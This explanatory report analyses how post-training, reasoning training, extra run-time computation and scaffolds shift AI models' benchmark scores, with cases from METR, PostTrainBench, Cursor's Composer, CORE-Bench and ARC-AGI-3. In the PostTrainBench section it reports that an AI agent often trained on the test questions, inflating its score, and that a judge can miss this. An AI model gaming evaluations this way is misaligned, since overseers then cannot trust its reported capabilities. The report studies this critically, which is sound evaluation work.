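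METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

### What a base model's low score measures

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much of the 5% reflects a lack of ability and how much reflects a poor prompt. It tested four small open base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, first in a fixed format and then with solved examples in the prompt and without the chat format. It compared both results with those of the version of each model that the developer had post-trained.

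| Benchmark | Base model, fixed format | Base model, better prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 87.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 29.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 85.0% |
| Weighted average, with two further benchmarks | 7.5% | 18.1% | 51.1% |

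Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, so a score of 8.5% can't measure scientific knowledge. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On average, the better prompt closed about a quarter of the gap to the post-trained version. It did almost nothing for function calling, which requires an exactly correct command.

METR had already put a demonstration in its base model's prompt, so the 5% includes some of this correction. The comparison still supports METR's suspicion that the gap would shrink with more work, but suggests that most of the gap would remain.

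A small amount of training doesn't close the gap either. Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, to train each base model for one benchmark at a time. Renting the chip cost up to about $30 per run. The best agent reached an average of 23.2%, not far above the score with the better prompt. Results on narrow targets were much stronger. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's post-trained version. That figure may be inflated, because the same agent often trained on the test questions in its function-calling runs. Runs that an automated judge caught doing this received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

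Raw base scores are also a flawed baseline because some of what pre-training adds seems to show up only after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared official base models with the best post-trained models at each level of training compute. The best post-trained scores rose fairly consistently with compute, while larger base models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones.

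Post-training also doesn't help everywhere. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), the share of multi-step function-calling tasks that the model gemma-4-12B never solved in any attempt fell from 53% to 26% after post-training. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same share rose from 22% to 45.4%. The post-trained model passed 14% of WebShop tasks on every attempt, while the base model passed none that reliably, but it could no longer solve some tasks that the base model could.

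### Training a released model further

Further training by another company may still improve a model a lot, even after its developer has post-trained it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and trained it further, first on code and then by reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on three benchmarks for both the original and the further-trained model in Cursor's scaffold. For two of the benchmarks, it also gives the score that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5.

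| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2, Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | none |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3% | 61.7% | 50.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 73.0% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages, further training seems to have added 8.6 points, but only 0.7 when compared with Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside a copy of its own scaffold, with the same tools, and Kimi K2.5 had no such training. Much of the 8.6 points may therefore come from the model getting used to Cursor's tools rather than getting better at fixing bugs. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is still 10.9 points when compared with Moonshot's figure. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding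 sessions and which has no outside score to check against.

Cursor later used much more data to train Composer 2.5, which it confirms builds on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports a score of 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.8 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi. The second round of training therefore did more than fit the model to a scaffold, unless the scaffold had also improved. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, which gives some outside support for the model's strength but doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

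### Reasoning training, measured in compute

The post-training that METR studied mostly taught GPT-4 to follow instructions and act as a basic agent. Reasoning training came later, with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of several models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
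2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably grew out of.
4. Read off the curve how much compute would produce the reasoning model's score, and divide by the compute of the ordinary model.

In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where p is the score, x is the logarithm (base 10) of the compute, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. If the reasoning model scores p*, the equivalent compute has the logarithm

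x′ = m + (1/k) × ln(p* / (1 − p*)),

and the CEG is 10^(x′ − x), with x taken from the ordinary model. A sigmoid is more realistic than a straight line because no score can pass 100%, but it makes high scores hard to convert. Suppose that k is 1 and the ordinary model scores 50%. Ten times the compute would then bring it to 73%, a hundred times to 88%, and a thousand times to 95%. Near the top of this curve, an error of seven points in the score changes the CEG tenfold.

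The method gives a CEG of about 9 for o1 at its high setting, compared with GPT-4o, on GPQA Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA). Ho and Berg repeated it on two maths benchmarks and with other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME, one of the maths benchmarks, as on GPQA Diamond.

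The calculation assumes that both models in a pair share a base, and outsiders rarely know whether they do. Ho and Berg thought o3 might be based on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training because Anthropic had described it, with extended thinking off, as an "upgraded version" of the earlier model. DeepSeek's models had a different problem, because V3, the apparent starting point for the reasoning model R1, had itself learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1. If a pair doesn't share a base, some of the measured gain may come from better pre-training.

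Another error works in the opposite direction, making the CEG too low. Newer models in a family benefit from better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of their progress to compute. This makes extra compute look more productive than it is, so the curve underestimates how much compute would be needed to match the reasoning model.

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch had paired results. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five points. The benchmarks with little gain include one on identifying where a photograph was taken and one on creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths, though they found exceptions. They also warn that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can check, so the share of real work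 that gains nothing could be well above a tenth.

Later results on thinking fit this pattern. *GIM* (2026) compared the same models at different thinking levels and found the largest gains on reasoning tasks and the smallest on knowledge or retrieval tasks.

### Training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model has different weights from its predecessor and writes far more before it answers. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run the same weights with extended thinking on or off. They credited training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and run-time computation with the further improvement from turning thinking on. The two contributed about equally. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each.

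The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this split in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as 3.5 Sonnet, so the share that Ho and Berg attributed to training included some of the effect of run-time computation. They mentioned the difference but did not correct for it.

Ord used the same data and accepted the same assumption about the shared base. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output length, drew a line through them, and measured how far 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own output length. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer output, which was up to 30 times the original length.

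| Benchmark | Gain at equal output length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's correction for length seems right, and his figures are a better answer than an even split if the question is what training adds at a fixed cost per answer. He attributes 82% of the gain to longer output, but a user of Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not have had that much of it by paying for more tokens, because, as Ord says, the training taught the model to use long chains of thought productively. Neither he nor Epoch had a result for 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain needed both the training and the longer output.

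*Thomson* (2026) covers all four combinations, although with a different kind of run-time computation. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, before and after the further training that produced a model called Thomson. It ran each version once per question, and then with Fusion, a method that costs four times as much to run. The scores are averages over four groups of benchmarks, and two of the scores are calculated from the reported gains.

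| | Single pass | With Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B as released | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| After further training | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Training added 6.8 points to a single pass but only 2.7 to a system that already used Fusion. Fusion added 6.1 points before the training and 2.0 after it. Together they added 8.8 points, well below the 12.9-point sum of their separate gains, and whichever came first accounted for most of the gain. Here training and run-time computation partly replaced each other, whereas in Ord's case the training made the extra computation useful. Developers who have trained a model have an interest in showing that training helps, but the order would still matter if the gains were somewhat smaller.

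Other recent tests show that a token budget can be misleading, because models may use little of it. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on raised multiple-choice scores by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget eightfold after that added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families tested. At the medium setting, the models had used only 7% to 20% of their budget.

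A tight budget causes the opposite problem. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens per answer on school maths, and the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking answers. With 2,048 tokens, the two modes drew level. Ord's comparison uses the length models actually wrote, not a cap, so it should largely avoid both problems.

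#### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord extended the argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, using 100 times more compute at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the run-time gain would take two 100-fold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times as much.

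Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. But it adds that the training also lets models do some tasks that no amount of run-time computation had made possible before, including many of METR's. It doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and better training methods can make the slope much steeper. This doubt is reasonable, since the figure rests on a few points from early reasoning models, although Ord found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with it.

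Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises the different objection that a model will write more when it takes on a bigger job, just as a person would need more hours. On this view, a gain should be attributed to run-time computation only if spending rises relative to the cost of human labour. The objection matters when comparing tasks of different lengths, but it has less force against Ord's table, where both models answered the same questions.

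### Who can change the weights?

METR's experiment shows a gain of 33 points, from 5% to 38%, when GPT-4's base model is treated as the fixed model. The gain is at most 8 points if the weights of the June 2023 version are held fixed, and even that includes the effect of a judge that METR had fine-tuned. The largest measured gains on an unchanged base model came from more training, and whether someone can get them depends on access to the weights.

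The developer of a closed model has full access and can keep training it after a safety test. METR's evaluation protocol suggests a safety margin partly to cover what the developer might add before the next round of tests. Customers can train the model only through a fine-tuning service, if one is offered. In 2024, OpenAI's service offered METR only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. METR thought the service probably adjusted only a small set of added or selected weights, and that full access might give substantially stronger results.

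Anyone who can pay for the computing can train an open-weight model further, as Cursor did. The price varies widely. Ten hours on one chip was enough to teach a model with 4 billion weights to call functions. Cursor spread its training of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, over data centres in three regions.

Post-training used to take far less compute than pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training and 4,000 of post-training for an open model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before reasoning training had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but post-training compute was growing much faster. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute budget went into further training and reinforcement learning. If that budget includes Moonshot's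 original work on Kimi K2.5, the base model, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot did. Training on that scale does not fit the definition of a post-training enhancement, which requires a small cost, even though the base model is the same.

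## How far can the scaffold alone move a current model's score?

The broadest evidence on how changing the scaffold affects a released model comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many models under more than one scaffold and records both accuracy and cost.

### One leaderboard, 18 models

Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on eight benchmarks. A benchmark typically had a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a specialist scaffold designed for that benchmark.

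Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy on average, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. When one model beat another on GAIA under the general scaffold, it also did so under the specialist one only about 58% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

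*Singularity-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents build scaffolds for other models, compared a scaffold written by Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold. The new scaffold raised MiniMax M3's mean score from 0.11 to 0.34, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse with it than with Claude Code. Each model attempted only five tasks, so MiniMax M3's gain is equivalent to little more than one extra success.

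The cost difference of up to about 100 times at equal accuracy may not come from the scaffold alone. The CORE-Bench chart that shows it draws a separate curve through each scaffold's best results, so two points at the same accuracy may belong to different models, such as a cheap model in a good scaffold and an expensive one in a poor scaffold. According to the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the costs also leave out the savings from caching (the discount for text that repeats an earlier request). Scaffolds differ in how much text they resend, so the difference in actual bills could be smaller or larger.

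#### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They then fitted three regressions:

1. Predict the logit score from the logarithm of the price, with a separate allowance for the difficulty of each benchmark. This accounted for about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519).
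2. Add a term for each model, and record how much the adjusted R² rises.
3. Take the model terms out, add a term for each scaffold instead, and record the rise again.

The scaffold terms raised it more. The analysis has to adjust for benchmark difficulty first because most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. Otherwise, high scores that come from an easy benchmark would look like an effect of its scaffold.

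The result holds for accuracy at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more, so the price term probably accounts for some of the difference between models before the model terms are added. The share also depends on the sample. All 18 models were frontier models when they came out, and differences between models would have explained more if the sample had included a few much weaker ones.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. A typical benchmark has two scaffolds, so the measured effect of a scaffold is largely the difference between its score and that of the general-purpose one, and a poor general-purpose scaffold makes every specialized scaffold look good. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the general-purpose scaffold, 42% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Claude Code's gain is 44 points over the general-purpose scaffold but 36 over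 the benchmark's own.

The leaderboard shows large differences, but its data are too coarse to attribute them to particular parts of a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold deliberately and published his hypotheses before collecting data. He ran five models on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question. The scaffolds were:

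- ReAct, in which a single model alternates between reasoning and actions;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles, writing a plan, carrying it out with tools, and judging whether the answer is good enough to submit;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then has it carry out the plan.

The scaffold gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds for a given model and level. A software defect ended some runs early, and the gap depends on how one counts those runs.

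| Model | Level 1, affected runs count as wrong | Level 1, affected runs left out | Level 2, affected runs count as wrong | Level 2, affected runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 points | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences between scaffolds. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so three equally good scaffolds would still show a gap of a few points by chance. Starace notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 narrowly exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the gap can't be negative.

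The gaps of 20 points or more are too large to dismiss in this way, but they still don't show how much a scaffold's structure adds to the score, because of three flaws that Starace himself reports.

#### The defect

Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, which ended 314 runs. All of these runs used Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planning step, so counting them as wrong lowers those scaffolds' scores but not ReAct's.

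For Opus 4.7 at Level 2, ReAct scored 56%, while Planner-Actor-Rater scored 70% if the affected runs count as wrong and 84% if they are excluded. Excluding those runs widens the gap between the two scaffolds at Level 2 but narrows the differences at Level 1. ReAct had looked like the best scaffold for Opus at Level 1, but without the affected runs all three scaffolds score nearly the same.

Starace treats the figures without the affected runs as the corrected ones, but they may be somewhat too favourable to the planning scaffolds. The error tended to appear after the software had removed earlier material from a long conversation to save space. Long conversations are probably more common on hard questions, so excluding those runs would leave an easier set. For Opus at Level 2, it seems safest to read 14 and 28 points as the two ends of a range.

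#### Unequal tools

The ReAct scaffold came unmodified from a public library. It had a web browser that the model steered page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in tools as well as in scaffold structure. At Level 2, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the others, and steering the browser may account for many of the extra calls.

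Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools. At Level 2 they are within about 4 points of each other for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, so the largest gap in the study nearly disappears when the tools are equal. But Haiku did much better with Planner-Actor-Rater (43% versus 23%), while Gemini did better with planner-then-executor (86% versus 75%). These two differences are better evidence than the 28-point gap that a scaffold's structure matters, and they are also evidence that no one structure is best for every model.

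#### Reasoning switched off

Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but turned this off because costs in pilot runs were unpredictable. The same restriction applied to every scaffold, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, a separate planning step may help a model more when it can't otherwise think before it acts, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in ordinary use.

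The study is also relevant to whether stronger models gain less from a good scaffold. Starace had predicted that they would, but his results at Level 2 did not support this.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In late 2025 the leaderboard's team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, and revised it to 95% within about a week. Their account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, lets us split the 53-point increase into two parts.

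The researcher Nicholas Carlini had told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold. The team checked, and under the original grading the model scored 78% with the Claude Code scaffold, 36 points higher than with CORE-Agent. The change of scaffold therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total jump.

The remaining 17 points came from corrections to the test, which changed nothing the model did. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a statistical range around the results. Where the three runs had agreed exactly, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks were vague enough to have more than one valid reading. The team regraded eight answers as correct and dropped one task that had become impossible because a dataset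 was no longer online.

The corrections probably matter less for the older score. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new, and the team says many grading errors only become apparent once agents are good enough to reach a correct answer by an unexpected route. But the account doesn't include a regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is 42% against 78%, both under the original grading.

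Extra computation doesn't explain the 36-point gain. According to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, the CORE-Agent run cost $169, while the higher-scoring run cost $87. Setting the model to high reasoning inside the weaker scaffold didn't help either. *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* lists the same 42% for CORE-Agent.

Three other Claude models ran in both scaffolds.

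| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Opus 4.1 scored highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. The percentages are consistent with a 45-task test, so its drop in Claude Code is four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is much less likely to be chance.

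The team says it doesn't know the cause and offers two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Both guesses loosely fit the table, since the two 4.5 models gained the most, but Sonnet 4 also gained and is neither a 4.5 model nor especially strong. Running CORE-Agent without its detailed instructions would help test the second guess, but the account doesn't report such a run.

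If the first guess is right, part of the 36 points comes from training, as with Cursor's model in Cursor's own scaffold. Even so, the ability was already in the weights when the team recorded 42%. A developer who builds a scaffold for another company's model, without access to its training, might not get the same gain. Gundlach and colleagues expect that tuning models and scaffolds together could favour the large developers.

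### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The other large jump is between two scores published on the same day. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, published both when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A model gets credit only for levels it completes, and it loses some of that credit if it needs more actions than a human baseline.

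Both versions give the model the same games with no hints about how to play them. They differ in how much of its earlier history the model can still see.

In the Standard harness, each request contains the earlier game screens and the model's earlier visible replies, but not its earlier private reasoning. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The prompt includes an invitation to write down anything worth keeping, so the model can preserve a discovery by repeating it in its visible replies.

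The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that only OpenAI's system can read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

ARC Prize's two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, so the results at equal settings give a fairer comparison.

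| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The scores differ by at least 36 points at every setting, and the higher-scoring run always cost less. Across the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. ARC Prize scores a single run rather than an average, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column of scores mean little.

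In the last row, the Provider Adapter scored 61.5 points higher at the "none" setting. If the model produces no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to carry forward, so compaction or some other difference between the two versions must be enough to produce a very large gain without stored reasoning.

#### What the model forgets

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July 2026, before Astra's release, when it examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. As the history grew, it lost the oldest moves too. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has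 an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate their effects by changing one component at a time while running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
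|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (close to Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the one sentence in the prompt that invited the model to make notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the earlier reasoning raised it by more than that.

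These shares are fragile, as Lencevicius acknowledges. He counted one run for each game and configuration, and he picked the games partly because the gap on them was large. Two runs of one game in the same configuration differed by 40 points. Counting a different run of that game would raise the third score in the table from 36.3 to 49.7 and cut the stored reasoning's share from 57% to 35%. The exact split is uncertain and may differ for Astra. The finding that summaries matter a great deal seems more secure, because the "none" row in ARC Prize's results suggests the same for another model.

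A second experiment by Lencevicius suggests that forgetting does harm when the model can't recover what it forgot. He built short synthetic tasks in which a model sees a fact early on and needs it later, and the scaffold drops the turn that contained the fact. The model succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. With the full history, it never failed in either version. A small Claude model showed the same contrast.

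In ARC-AGI-3, the rules a player has worked out exist only in the player's memory. In most software tasks, an agent can reopen a file it has forgotten. Context management may therefore matter less in software tasks, which would fit METR's finding of no significant difference between the scaffolds it compared on its mostly software-based tasks.

#### Which score is Astra's?

ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so models from different companies can be compared. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with this interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

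The higher score is the relevant one for judging what a fixed model can do. The additions contain no knowledge of the games, cost nothing extra, and can be switched on by any developer. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them in a condition they weren't trained for. Using the same interface for every model isn't quite neutral if some companies' models depend more on stored reasoning than others do.

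The lower score is still the right one to compare with older results from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had run in the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is a very large improvement in the model itself.

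### Which gains count as the model's own ability?

The score gaps in these studies have several causes. A gain from the scaffold shows what the model can do only if the model's own work produced the extra success.

| Cause of the gap | Where it occurred | Does the gain draw out the model's ability? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug or a missing tool in the weaker scaffold | Starace's lost runs; ReAct without a search tool | Yes, but the correction works only once |
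| Context management | The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses | Yes |
| Extra run-time computation | Some specialist scaffolds on the leaderboard | Yes, at the larger budget |
| Task-specific knowledge from people | Hand-built scaffolds for known ARC-AGI-3 games | Only in part |

Fixing a bug reveals ability that the test had hidden, and METR's guidelines would class the failures the bug caused as spurious. But the size of the gain depends more on the old scaffold's flaws than on the new one's strengths. If a scaffold crashes on a fifth of its tasks, the repair may add up to 20 points, which can be gained only once. Adding a missing tool is similar if any serious user would supply it, such as web search for questions about the web. Corrected grading doesn't belong in any of the rows, since the model's answers stay the same.

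Context management is the clearest case of drawing out ability, because the scaffold returns to the model only what the model itself observed or worked out. Almost all of Astra's extra 36 points at maximum effort seem to come from context management.

Gains from extra run-time computation are harder to credit to the scaffold. A system that makes ten attempts shows what the weights can achieve in ten attempts, and a simple scaffold given the same amount of computation might have done as well. ARC-AGI-3 scores alone can't rule this out, because they count the actions taken in the game but not the model's thinking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) shows one way to separate the scaffold's effect from that of extra computation. It compared scaffolds that change as the agent gains experience with control runs that repeatedly refined their play inside a fixed scaffold.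 The changing scaffolds still did clearly better on ARC-AGI-3, so extra effort alone doesn't explain their advantage. Extra computation is hardly a concern for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench and Astra on ARC-AGI-3, because the better scaffold also cost less.

A score is most likely to mislead when people have written their own knowledge into the scaffold. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game in a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on a game the scaffold's makers hadn't prepared for. Nearly all of the first score must have depended on what the makers had put in.

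In most cases, it is less clear which part of a scaffold raised the score. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on analyzing spatial biology data, which records where in a tissue each gene is active. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a simple scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in the Latch agent, a scaffold for biological data. The Latch agent's 13.6-point gain over Claude Code may come from better tools, expert advice on which method to use, or both, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

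One sign of built-in knowledge is that a gain shrinks on tasks the scaffold's builder hasn't seen. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured this with scaffolds that models wrote for themselves. Each model built a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, received the results from five games, and revised its code twice. Across 27 such attempts, the revisions added 8.4 points on the five games but only 2.8, about a third as much, on twenty games that had played no part in the revisions. The smaller gain has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so it might be zero.

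Scaffolds designed by people have done far better on the same public games than the ones Opus 5 built for itself, which averaged about 40 on the twenty games. TNW mentions one from Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, and Lehmann and Vahdati list several others that reach 100. Some of the difference may come from human insight, since anyone can study these games in advance. Some of it is probably due to memory, because several of the successful scaffolds kept a complete record of play, while the ones Opus 5 wrote consulted the model only 14 to 18 times per game. Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for more of the difference, at least for a strong model. The scaffolds Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, slightly less than it scored with ARC Prize's simple scaffold when its reasoning was preserved.

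A safety test may have to include human knowledge. If the concern is what a team of experts could do with a model, the experts will write down what they know, so the relevant score is the one the model gets with that knowledge.

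## Do more attempts and better scaffolds give a model new abilities?

A scaffold may raise a model's score by helping it solve problems it could never solve before, or by helping it solve the same problems more often. If scaffolds mostly make success more frequent, testers can see most of what a better scaffold would bring out by running a plain one many times. But if a better scaffold makes new problems solvable, testers could miss them no matter how many times they run the plain one.

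### Attempts and selection

Running a fixed model many times on the same task helps only if at least one attempt is correct and something then recognises it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time. If the selector picks a correct answer only half the time when one exists, the success rate falls to 43%. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem on any attempt.

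A tester can't easily tell whether p, the chance of success per attempt, is zero or just very small. After 128 failures in a row, p could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, another 200 attempts would very probably include a success.

The formula also needs care on a whole benchmark, because p differs from task to task. Three benchmarks could each have an average success rate of 2% and respond to repetition very differently:

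| How the 2% average arises | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| The model has a 2% chance on every task | 87% |
| It has a 4% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest | 49% |
| It always solves 2 tasks in 100 and never solves the others | 2% |

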